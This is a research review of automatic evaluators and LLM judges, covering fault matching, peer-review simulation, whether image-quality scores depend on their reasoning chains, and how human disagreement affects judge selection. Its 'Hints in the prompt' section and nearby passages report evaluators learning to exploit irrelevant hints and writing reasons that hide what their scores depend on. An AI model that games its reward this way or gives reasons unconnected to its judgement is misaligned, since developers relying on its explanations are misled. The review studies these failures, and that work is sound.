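In *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people list the noticeable weaknesses of each generated video and compared their lists with an automatic evaluator's. A language model matched weaknesses between the two lists. A weakness on both lists is a true positive, one that only the evaluator listed is a false positive, and one that only people listed is a false negative. This is more demanding than measuring recall alone, because invented weaknesses count against the evaluator.

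However, the published algorithm adds an extra true positive whenever both lists contain at least one fault, even if none of them match. Suppose a person notes that an apple falls upwards, and the evaluator complains only that the apple is too red. There is one false positive, one false negative and one true positive from the bonus. The F1 score is

2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.5

The evaluator gets half marks for identifying the wrong fault in a faulty video. This makes some sense as credit for recognising that something was wrong, but it combines whether the evaluator noticed a fault with whether it identified the right one, and separate scores would be clearer.

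An evaluator can also get a high F1 score by marking everything as faulty. On video editing and continuation tasks, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro scored 67.8% on F1 but 0 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero when an evaluator separates good cases from bad ones no better than chance. These scores fit an evaluator that marked every video as faulty when about half of them were.

Zhang and colleagues used the mismatches to improve the evaluator's instructions. Another model rewrote the prompt using the lists of missed and invented faults, and the team kept the version that did best on validation videos. The instructions for physical errors grew from one sentence to ten rules, such as comparing a moving object with fixed ones before concluding that it has changed size. On physical and logical errors, the F1 score of the smaller Seed 2.0 Lite rose from 65.6% to 79.4%, and its Matthews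 coefficient rose from 0.37 to 0.58.

Much of this gain came from existing methods of rewriting prompts. Fault matching added 0.05 to the Matthews coefficient on average, but lowered it by 0.03 in one of the six comparisons. The test set had only about 200 videos across three kinds of task, so a few videos could account for differences of that size.

### Reviews with a close score and few shared criticisms

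Peer review of scientific papers is a convenient test because reviewers give both a rating and a list of weaknesses. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rating*, had language models review 1,000 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Qwen3-235B split the human and AI reviews into separate points and identified which ones matched.

Each paper had three to five human reviews, which often made different points. The researchers compared the AI review with each human review separately and kept the highest recall. If the AI review recovered one of the four weaknesses the first reviewer listed, three of the second's five and none of the third's, it scored 60%. This gives credit to a model that agrees closely with one expert. But papers with more reviewers offer more chances of a high score, and the researchers had excluded papers whose ratings differed widely.

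| | Average rating error | Weaknesses recovered | Share of its own points that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 25% | 28% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.14 | 42% | 19% | 0.25 |

The small Qwen3-8B came slightly closer to the human ratings than the other model but found far fewer of the criticisms human reviewers made. Its closer ratings mean very little, because human ratings bunch together. On the scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, 44% of the reviewers gave a 6 and 26% gave a 5. A program that gave every paper a 6 without reading it would have an average error of at most about 0.97, which is lower than either model's.

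The difference in reasons is also smaller than it looks from recall alone. GPT-5.2 wrote more comprehensive critiques, but a smaller share of its points matched any reviewer's, so the two models are almost equal on F1, which combines recall and precision. Some of GPT-5.2's unmatched criticisms may have been valid points that every reviewer missed, and others may have been padding, but there is no way to distinguish them by matching. Li and colleagues consider the lower precision acceptable because the review is richer. Wang and colleagues' limit of five reasons would have made the comparison fairer.

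Across nine general-purpose models, those that recovered more of the weaknesses human reviewers had identified tended to have smaller rating errors, with a correlation of −0.78. Li and colleagues conclude from this that a model must share human reviewers' criticisms to score papers reliably. But two Llama 3.1 models, which had by far the lowest recall and the largest errors, account for most of the correlation. Among the other seven, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.27. Word overlap was a worse indicator of rating accuracy, since models with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to have larger rating errors.

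### Scores corrected after the explanation

In their study of user satisfaction in China, Wang and colleagues had an evaluator write a short reason with each predicted score. The reason was a positive comment if the evaluator predicted satisfaction, and otherwise the main cause of dissatisfaction, chosen from a fixed set of categories. Users had recorded their own reasons for low scores, so the evaluator's reasons can be compared directly with theirs, but the researchers treated the evaluator's reasons as auxiliary and based their main results on the scores.

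They also adjusted the scores after the evaluator had written its reasons. They ranked each user's replies by predicted score, then replaced the predictions with scores in the same proportions as the user's past scores. Suppose a strict user has given equal numbers of 3s and 4s, and the evaluator predicts a 4 and a 5 for two new replies. The adjusted scores are 3 and 4. The researchers count a score of 3 or below as dissatisfied, so the user is now predicted to be dissatisfied with the first reply, but the evaluator's comment on it is still positive.

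In a test with 20 users, this adjustment raised the evaluator's F1 for finding disappointing replies from 0.35 to 0.41 without changing its explanations.

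## Whether an evaluator's score depends on the reasons it writes

The Chinese satisfaction study adjusts scores after the explanation is written, which openly separates the score from the explanation. Most reasoning evaluators write a reasoning chain and then the score, but that order doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the chain. The model still has the image in its input when it produces the score, so it can write a sensible, even useful, chain and then score the image as if the chain weren't there. Rationale consistency wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't involve the score.

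The difference matters to anyone who reads the chain to check the score. If an evaluator writes that the neon signs are gibberish and gives the street scene a 2.5, a developer will assume that the lettering lowered the score.

### Rewards that check only the score

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Insight*, describe an image evaluator that many later studies build on. They took the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it by reinforcement learning on about 7,000 photographs from KonIQ-10k. For each photograph, the model writes eight answers, each with a chain followed by a score. An answer earns one point for the correct format and another if its score is within 0.35 of the average rating. What the chain says earns nothing. The algorithm then compares the eight answers:

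advantage = (reward − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Suppose the street scene, with its average rating of 4.0, is in the training set, and three of the eight answers give scores between 3.65 and 4.35. Those three get an advantage of about 1.3 and the other five about −0.8. Training then makes every word of the three more likely and every word of the five less likely. If one of the three praises the "crisp, legible signs", that remark becomes more likely. If one of the five points out the gibberish and gives a 3, that comment becomes less likely, even though it is the only accurate one about the lettering.

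Q-Insight also learned a second task, naming the type and severity of the damage in 7,000 other images. Adding this task raised the average rank correlation over seven datasets from 0.739 to 0.783. The labels for this task are facts about the image, but the reward again depends only on the final answer.

Another well-known evaluator, VisualQuality-R1, earns rewards for putting images in the right order. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, explain the method. The model scores each image several times, and the spread of those scores gives a probability that image A is better than image B:

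P(A over B) = Φ((mean score of A − mean score of B) / √(variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 4 and 3 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 84%. An answer gets a higher reward when its score brings this probability closer to the one derived from human ratings. Chen and colleagues extend the reward to separate scores for sharpness, colour, noise and composition. This gives a user more detail, but the reward still depends only on the scores, not on the written reasons.

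### Replacing the chain

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether such training improves scores through the reasoning chain. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using either the score-based or the rank-based reward. They trained some on KonIQ-10k and others on KADID-10k, a set of deliberately damaged photographs.

The first test was whether training had done more than reduce random error. Each model scored every image 512 times, which gave 512 complete sets of scores for each test set. The untrained model's best set still had a lower rank correlation with human ratings than a typical set from the trained model. A stricter comparison used the average of the untrained model's scores for each image. The trained models stayed well ahead on images like those in training. On unfamiliar datasets, the averaged scores often did as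 well as a single score from a trained model, so there the training had mostly made the scores steadier.

The researchers then kept the image and the instructions fixed and replaced the chain before the model gave its score. The replacement was either a chain the same model had written about another, randomly chosen image or meaningless filler of the same length. The table gives rank correlations on KADID-10k for models trained on that dataset and for the untrained originals. The last column shows how closely the scores after a swap matched the ratings of the image the new chain described.

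| Model | Own chain | Filler | Swapped chain | Swapped chain, against the other image's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, score-trained | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 7B, rank-trained | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, score-trained | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

When given a chain written for another image, the untrained models matched that image's ratings about as well as they had matched the correct image's ratings with their own chains. The swap moved 74% of the rank-trained model's scores towards the other image's quality, compared with about half expected by chance, but the movements were too small to change their order much. The trained 32B model was in between, and its scores followed the swapped chain more closely than the correct image.

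By contrast, replacing the chain with filler made little difference. No model lost more than 0.013, and the untrained 7B model did slightly better. Putting the chain's words in random order also had little effect. So the models gained almost nothing from a true chain, although a false one could badly mislead the untrained models and the 32B model.

Swapping in a reasoning chain from another image is a crude test, because a chain about a dog in a car plainly doesn't describe a city street. A trained model may have sensibly learned to disregard text that doesn't fit the picture. It would be harder for the model to disregard a correct chain with one false statement in it, such as that the signs are easy to read.

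### Exchanging chains between models

To find out whether the trained models' chains were any better, Li and colleagues exchanged chains written about the same image. The trained model scored images with the untrained model's chains, and the other way round. These are again rank correlations on KADID-10k:

| Trained model | Neither part trained | Only the chain from the trained model | Only the scorer trained | Both |
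|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, score-trained | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 7B, rank-trained | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 32B, score-trained | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The trained models wrote much more useful chains, which raised the untrained 7B model from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained 7B models scored almost as well with the untrained model's chains as with their own. Training had improved both the chain and the direct judgement of the image, and at this size either improvement alone gave nearly the same score as both together.

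Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that at 32B the chain accounts for most of the gain, but their results with filler make this doubtful. With only filler in place of reasons, the trained 32B model scored 0.81 and the untrained one 0.59. That gap of 0.21 is most of the total improvement of 0.24. The trained model scored only 0.66 when given the untrained model's chains, so those chains hurt its performance compared with filler. The larger model seems easier to mislead with poor reasons, but this doesn't show that it needs good ones.

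In a further test, the researchers changed the model's internal state instead of its text. They trained a linear model to predict an image's average rating from the numbers inside the network at the last word of the chain. Then they altered those numbers so that the prediction rose or fell by up to one point on the five-point scale. The rank correlation changed by at most 0.005, no more than when they made an equally large change in an irrelevant direction.

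They take this as evidence that the score doesn't rely on the quality information stored there. But rank correlation is a poor way to detect the effect. If steering had raised every score by a full point, the images would still have the same order and the correlation would not have changed. The average change in the scores would be much better evidence.

### Hints in the prompt

A reward based only on the score can also train an evaluator to use information unrelated to the picture. Li and colleagues added a hint to the scoring instructions for each image in KADID-10k. The hint was either the letter A or B, a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source, a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50, or a neutral sentence that appeared either eight times or once.

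For each kind of hint, the researchers trained two 7B models on the same images in the same order. In the "linked" model's training data, about 90% of the hints matched the image's rating, so A, for instance, usually went with highly rated images. The control model's training data had the same hints in random order, so they did not predict the ratings. The researchers then tested both models with matching hints, reversed hints, and no hints.

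| Hint | Model | Matching | Reversed | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Linked | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| | Control | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| Good or bad source | Linked | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 |
| | Control | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| Preliminary rating | Linked | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 |
| | Control | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Length of text | Linked | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 |
| | Control | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.823 |

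A developer who saw only the first column of results would always choose the linked model. The control models are needed to show that its advantage came from the link. They were trained on the same text and images, but their results barely changed when the hints were reversed. If the linked model had really become better at judging pictures, its advantage would have survived the reversal.

The letter A does not indicate quality, but the training algorithm cannot account for that. Among the eight or so answers to an image marked A, those with slightly higher scores were more often close to the average rating, so they received more reward. Over thousands of images, that was enough to connect the letter with a higher score. The effect was small. Changing B to A on the same image raised the linked model's score by 0.11 points, while repeating the neutral sentence raised it by 0.59 and a favourable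 source description raised it by 1.36.

The models that learned from explicit hints also seem to have learned less about the pictures. Without any hint, they scored 0.78 and 0.76, while their controls scored 0.82. The models that learned from letters or length did as well as their controls.

Some of the weakness was there before training. The untrained model's correlation was 0.82 with matching preliminary ratings and −0.32 with reversed ones. Training with random hints almost eliminated the weakness, because following the hints no longer helped. This suggests that developers who know which irrelevant details might influence their evaluator can reduce that influence by shuffling those details in the training data.

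An evaluator's written reasons often won't show what its score depends on. In a dataset of generated images, one generator's pictures may get higher ratings than the rest, and an evaluator could learn to recognise that generator's colours or lighting. The reward would not encourage it to mention this in its reasons. It could write about sharpness and composition while its score depended on which generator made the picture.

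### Attention, sufficiency and dependence

Zhao and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about Q-Insight. They conclude that training moved the basis of its score from the image to the text of its own chain of reasoning. When a language model produces a word or number, its attention weights determine how much each earlier part of its input and output contributes. As Q-Insight produced its score, 95% of the attention went to its chain of reasoning and 5% to the image, excluding the fixed instructions. Zhao and colleagues argue that such models do well on unfamiliar datasets because a chain of fewer than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) replaces about 1,000 tokens of image data and leaves out much of what is specific to one collection of photographs.

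Li and Nishida (2026), in *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, also measured attention in models of this kind and found that the score depended almost entirely on the image. Their version of Q-Insight was trained only to score images, not to name damage, and they weighed the contributions differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Even the 95% figure wouldn't show that the score depends on what the chain says. As the model writes each word, it also attends to the image, so its internal state at that word can carry visual information the word doesn't express. When the model produces the score, it could use that information from the chain's positions and make little use of the wording. This may be why filler can work as well as a real chain, since the model can process the image at the filler positions too. Li, Zhu and colleagues give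 a similar reason for seeing no conflict with Zhao's result: the model can attend to the chain when scoring without the chain's content determining the score.

A chain of reasoning is sufficient if someone who never saw the image could work out the score from the text. Li and Nishida tested this by hiding the image and having the model score from its own text. Q-Insight's average rank correlation over six datasets fell from 0.79 to 0.71. When they rewarded text from which the model could recover the score, the text-only correlation rose to 0.76. Removing words like "good", "moderate" and "poor" from the text hardly changed the results, so the model wasn't simply relying on a verdict stated in the text.

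Most of the information needed for the score is therefore in the text, which explains why the trained models' chains helped the untrained ones so much. But a chain may contain this information even if the model's own score came directly from the image. Testing whether the score depends on the chain requires changing the chain and checking whether the score changes. Of these studies, only *Of Chains and Gains* did that while still giving the model the image.

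Reasoning chains helped train RALI, a lightweight evaluator from Zhao and colleagues, but RALI writes none when it scores an image. Zhao and colleagues had Q-Insight write about RALI's training images, then adjusted a small image encoder so that its numerical code for each image was close to the code for Q-Insight's text. To score a new image, RALI compares the image's code with 250 stored reference codes, each of which has a score, and takes a weighted average of those scores. RALI has about 4% of Q-Insight's parameters, yet its average rank correlation over seven datasets is 0.779, against 0.783 for Q-Insight. Li and colleagues limit their findings to how a model uses its chain when scoring, and leave open what writing chains contributes during training.

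Zhao and colleagues offer evidence that writing reasons helps scoring a lot, but the difference they found could come entirely from an extra training task. They trained Qwen2.5-VL to score without writing reasons, and it averaged 0.744, compared with 0.783 for Q-Insight. Their figures for Q-Insight are identical to those of the version that had also learned to name damage. The Q-Insight paper reports 0.739 for a model that wrote reasons and learned only to score. If Zhao's model also learned only to score, as the description suggests, then 0.739 is the fairer comparison, and writing reasons brought no benefit.

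### Language-model judges with and without written reasons

Researchers studying judges of text have mostly asked the simpler question of whether writing reasons first makes the verdict more accurate. The answer depends on the task and on how one reads the score.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared four judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. Developers usually take the most likely score, but they can also calculate the mean of all the scores, weighted by probability. For example, a judge might give one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4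 and 6.6.

When Wang, Zhang and Choi took the mean of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, judges that assigned scores did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known winners, Llama's accuracy at scoring answers separately rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when it gave no explanation first. With the most likely score instead of the mean, accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.2%. The probabilities were more concentrated after an explanation. For example, a judge that had argued for a 7 would put nearly all its probability on 7, so the mean would no longer reflect that it had been close to giving an 8.

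Explanations helped more when the judge had to name the better of two answers. Without them, the accuracy of the small judge Prometheus 2 on one benchmark fell from 75% to 33%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o, however, did better on RewardBench without explaining. These models are all old, and their explanations were brief.

Newer models can write long chains of reasoning because they were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the same Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with their reasoning mode switched on and off. Reasoning improved accuracy most on maths and code. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, and the possible benefit shrank as the models got larger. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also reports better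 results with reasoning, using Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench.

Zhang and colleagues examined individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something step by step, such as a calculation. It was mostly redundant when the better answer was obvious, and it hurt when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. They propose a program that decides for each comparison whether reasoning is worthwhile.

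This may also explain why image evaluators need their reasoning chains so little. A model checking a long calculation has to store intermediate results, and the chain is a convenient place for them. Blur and noise are visible at once, and describing them adds no new information.

Writing out reasons can affect a judge's consistency as well as its accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether judges agreed with themselves. On hard questions, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent without a written explanation, while some of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

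*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict disagreement among people, which averages can leave out. The models estimated what share of people would give a particular label, for example whether a post is hateful or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. The study compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models. On items that divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the real split in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample, where most items were less divisive, they came closer in 62%. Asking the ordinary chat models to reason before answering helped in 70% of comparisons on the divisive items.

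Reasoning itself wasn't the problem. Ni and colleagues point out that models like R1 train on questions with a single correct answer, which prepares them poorly for predicting that half of people will say yes. A developer who wants an evaluator to flag pictures that film-makers will love and shopkeepers will hate might do better with a model that hasn't had that training.

### A separate reward for the reasons

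If rewarding the score doesn't make the reasons accurate, a developer can reward the reasons separately. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MR-IQA-2*, do this by acting on them. Their evaluator writes what is wrong with a photograph and gives a rating. An image editor then tries to fix the faults it named, and a separate judge model scores the photograph before and after:

reward for the reasons = judge's score after editing − judge's score before editing

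This reward changes only how the evaluator writes its reasons, while a second reward, based on human ratings, changes only how it gives its rating. If the evaluator gives noise as the flaw in a picture that is really too dark, removing the noise shouldn't improve the picture much, so that reason earns little reward even if the rating is perfect.

The researchers tested the reasons on 5,866 images. Edits based on their evaluator's reasons raised the judge's score by 0.79 on average. Edits based on Q-Insight's reasons raised it by 0.21, and those based on an untrained model's reasons lowered it by 0.14. The same judge had supplied the training reward, so the comparison favours their evaluator. But the order was the same when Q-Insight was the judge, and when GPT-5.6 Sol chose among the three edited versions, it picked the one based on their evaluator's reasons 81% of the time.

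However, better reasons made almost no difference to the ratings. The average rank correlation over six datasets was 0.812, compared with 0.810 for the team's previous evaluator. One would expect this if the rating depends mainly on the image. The method rewards reasons that are useful to an editor, but the separate rewards don't encourage the evaluator to base its rating on those reasons. The method also allows only basic repairs that don't change the content, so it can't reward an evaluator for noticing that the neon signs are gibberish.

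### Evaluators that nobody has tested this way

Nobody seems to have published a chain swap on an evaluator that learned from human reasons. The obvious candidates are the model that Li and colleagues trained with the Q-Reasoning explanations and the text judges that earned rewards for matching the reasons in HelpSteer3. The text judges earned nothing for good reasons if the verdict was wrong, but they could still have learned to produce good reasons and correct verdicts without basing the verdicts on the reasons.

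Larger models are also untested. The 32B model followed a false chain of reasoning much more than the 7B models did, which might mean that larger models' scores depend more on the reasons they write. But this compares only two sizes in one model family, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these.

The chain experiments used photographs whose main faults were problems such as blur, noise and poor light. The chain might matter more for semantic errors in generated images. A model has to read a sign to find that it is gibberish, and it has to compare the picture with the prompt to find that a street is too empty. These checks resemble the step-by-step verification that helps text judges. A researcher could test this by taking a correct chain about the street scene, changing only the sentence about the lettering, and checking whether the score changes.

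## How the choice of human label affects which automatic evaluator looks best

Most developers choose the evaluator that agrees with people most often, and few test whether an evaluator's score depends on its reasons. To measure agreement, they ask several people to rate each item in a test set, reduce the answers to one "gold label", often by majority vote, and count how often the evaluator gives the same label. If three people judge whether a comment is toxic and answer no, no and yes, the majority label is "no". An evaluator that answers "yes" is marked wrong, just as it would be if all three people had said no.

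This is fair if the comment has one right answer and the third person made a mistake. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examined what happens when more than one answer is reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why an item can have several reasonable answers. The item may lack context, such as whether a comment came from a stranger, which would make it an insult, or from a friend, which would make it a joke. Or the criterion may be vague because nobody has properly defined a word such as "stereotype".

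### What a forced choice leaves out

Most of these tests use forced-choice ratings, so a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. For a yes/no question, the possible response sets are yes, no, and both.

Guerdan and colleagues explain the recorded answers by how people really interpret the item, what mistakes they make, and how they choose when both answers seem reasonable. In symbols,

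forced-choice answers = F × E × θ

θ lists the share of people who would settle on each response set if they read carefully. The matrix E gives the probability that someone reports a different set by mistake, and F gives the probability that someone with a particular set picks each answer. The model assumes these probabilities are the same for every rater.

Suppose people are asked whether the street scene follows its prompt, which called for bustling streets. After a careful look, 20% would accept only "yes", 30% only "no", and 50% either answer. But a fifth of that last group miss how empty the street is and report only "yes", so the reported response sets are 30% yes, 30% no and 40% both. If three quarters of the people who reported both pick "yes" when forced to choose, the recorded split is 60% yes and 40% no. The gold label is then "yes", although after a careful look more people would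 accept only "no" than only "yes".

The 60–40 split alone isn't enough to work out the mix of firm and flexible opinions behind it, because many different mixes would produce the same split. Hiring more raters would only make the estimate of the split more precise.

### A judge that breaks ties the other way

An evaluator can also rate both answers as reasonable, and when it has to pick one, it may choose differently from people. Suppose a website tests two language-model judges on 100 comments. People consider 20 comments clearly toxic and 50 clearly harmless. They find both answers reasonable for the other 30, but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one.

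| Comments | People's forced choice | Judge A's forced choice | Judge B's forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clearly toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic for 15 |
| 30 that could be either | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| 50 clearly harmless | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic for 45 |
| Agreement with people | | 70% | 90% |

The usual check favours judge B. But suppose the website asks both judges for response sets, which include every answer a judge would accept. Judge A matches people on all 100 comments, including the 30 debatable ones for which people accept both answers. Judge B accepts only "not toxic" for those 30 and gets ten of the 70 clear ones wrong.

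If the website wants to hide every comment that could reasonably count as toxic, people would hide 50. Judge A would hide the same 50, while judge B would hide 20, including five harmless ones. If the website wants to hide only clearly toxic comments, judge A's response sets again match people's exactly, and judge B makes ten mistakes.

However, judge A keeps its advantage only if the website asks it for response sets in actual use as well as in the test. If the website wanted to hide only clearly toxic comments but acted on forced choices, judge A would hide 30 comments too many. Judge B would then be the better choice, as the usual check suggested.

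### Eleven rating tasks

The final version of the study by Guerdan and colleagues covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The judges that looked best under standard forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than the judges chosen using response sets. The first preprint, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported a figure of 34%, but it tested only five models on one set of online comments.

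A later draft, which covers eight models, describes the experiments in detail. The tasks included judging whether comments were toxic, whether summaries were fluent, and whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers tested the judges for two uses. In content filtering, a judge decides which outputs to block, and its score is the share of its decisions that match people's. In prevalence estimation, a judge estimates how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are toxic or the share of comparisons the chatbot wins, and its score is the difference between its estimate and people's.

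Both uses need a threshold. An operator might count a comment as toxic if at least half of people include "toxic" in their response sets. The threshold is a policy decision, and a cautious operator would set it lower.

The researchers' preferred check compares response sets directly. For each possible answer, it squares the difference between the share of people who accept the answer and the share of attempts in which the judge accepts it. It then adds up the squares, and a lower total is better. The researchers ran each judge ten times per item to estimate how often it accepts each answer.

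The human side of the comparison is less solid because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to simulate people's response sets by assuming a value for β, the probability that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and the threshold for removal is 50%. If β is 0, only those 40% accept "toxic", and the comment stays up. If β is 0.3, 30% of the other raters also accept it, which brings the total to 58%, and the comment is removed.

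The researchers could measure β for the judges, and it varied widely, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. They then tried values from the judges' range as β for people. When people's β was low, comparing the full split of forced choices worked almost as well as comparing response sets, but the gap widened once β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Majority labels did worse even when β was small.

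In the fluency task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to people's forced choices on one common measure. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate. This happened even with people's β set to 0, because the judges still rated both answers as reasonable for some summaries. In another comparison, described in Guerdan's notes on the published code, o3-mini was the best judge but came fourth under the usual check.

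Response sets had an advantage in these experiments because the right decision was also defined using response sets, so a check based on them would naturally predict performance well. The results still show that ordinary models resolve doubtful cases differently enough to change their ranking. How often this misleads a real developer depends on people's β, which still needs to be measured by asking people.

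### Responses that divide people

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also tested evaluators on items that divided raters. The study collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each of 750 chatbot responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of responses. It tested six reward models, four language-model judges, and 56 language models whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each response.

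The evaluators' scores correlated less well with average human ratings when the responses were similar in quality or divided the raters. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model will give different scores to responses that people like equally, and so push a chatbot towards one of them. In the same study, 25 language models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of which compared it to a river or a weaver. The researchers did not test whether reward models had caused this similarity.

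Some of the drop in correlation would occur even with a perfect evaluator. Suppose the true averages of all the responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each measured average has a standard error of 0.2. An evaluator that output every true average would have a correlation of about 0.93 with the measured ones. Among responses whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, its correlation would be about 0.71, because random error makes up half the variance in the measured averages.

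Disagreement also makes each average noisier, and some of the groups were small (the most divisive 2% of 750 responses is only 15). The researchers ranked responses by entropy, which measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the five scores but ignores the distance between them, so a response with half 3s and half 4s counts as no less divisive than one with half 1s and half 5s. The study is good evidence that agreement on a whole test set can hide poor agreement on contested items, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the evaluators themselves.

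*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in the UPHELD dataset. Professional scriptwriters wrote conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or cooking a recipe. Language models then wrote alternative replies, and five people compared each one with the scriptwriter's reply. They rated how similar the two replies were in content and style, and whether the model's reply reasonably continued the conversation.

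All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The researchers grouped the items by how many people had given the most common rating and measured how often language-model judges matched it.

| People who agreed | Judge answering yes or no | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

If the most common rating is right, a yes/no judge that looks 93% accurate on the unanimous items is therefore wrong about a quarter of the time on the most contested ones. A developer who removed contested items from the test set to get clean labels would see only the 93% figure. The two columns aren't comparable, because a judge with two answers to choose from will agree by chance more often than one with five.

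### Hard items, careless raters and several right answers

Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. But the same pattern would appear if every item were equally easy and the raters were just careless. Suppose each question has one right answer, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and each of five raters is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. When all five agree, they are right 98.6% of the time, but when they split three to two, the majority is right only 70% of the time. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore appear to drop from 99% accuracy on unanimous items to 70% on three-to-two splits when scored against the majority.

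The pattern would also appear if both answers were reasonable. The researchers address this by having GPT-4o write two replies at the same point in a conversation and then judge whether their content was similar. GPT-4o judged the content similar for 93% of the UPHELD conversations and 74% of a set of open-ended questions. They take this as evidence that most UPHELD conversations have a well-defined right reply.

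Artificial Hivemind found that models repeated themselves heavily even on requests with many good answers, which casts doubt on that inference. If a model always compares time to a river, that doesn't mean the river is the only good metaphor. Having people each write two replies to the same message would be a better test.

One UPHELD record shows why people can disagree about a reply. A customer is shopping for a car, and the assistant has asked what size they want. The model's next reply asks what the customer would use a truck for, how many passengers it must carry and what the budget is. One rater marked this continuation unreasonable, perhaps because the displayed conversation never mentioned a truck. Another person might think a salesperson should ask those questions.

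A developer could separate the causes by going back to the raters. The table shows what each cause would probably produce.

| Cause of disagreement | Same rater, some weeks later | More time or expertise | Request for every reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | Often answers differently | Agreement rises | Sets vary when the rater repeats the task |
| Hard item with one right answer | May answer differently | People converge on the right answer | Some accept both until they learn more |
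| Several right answers | Usually finds the same answers reasonable | Disagreement remains | Many accept both |

A rater who is asked again might change their forced choice because both answers are reasonable, so it would be better to repeat the response-set question than the forced choice. It would also help to tell some raters who the user is and what the user wants. If those raters agree more, the disagreement came from missing context, and if they don't, they may have different tastes.

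Neither UPHELD nor *Artificial Hivemind* reports such repeat ratings. Collecting them from five raters for each of 200 contested items would take 1,000 extra ratings, a small addition to UPHELD's 153,578. Without them, calling contested items "hard" risks training an evaluator to be confident about questions that have no single answer.

### Predicting how people will split

An evaluator could predict what share of people will prefer each answer instead of naming one winner. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to do this for pairs of chatbot answers. The model may write its reasons before giving a probability.

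Their more successful method needs only one person's choice for each pair. The evaluator predicts a probability p that answer B will win. If y is 1 when the rater chose B and 0 when they chose A, the reward is

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

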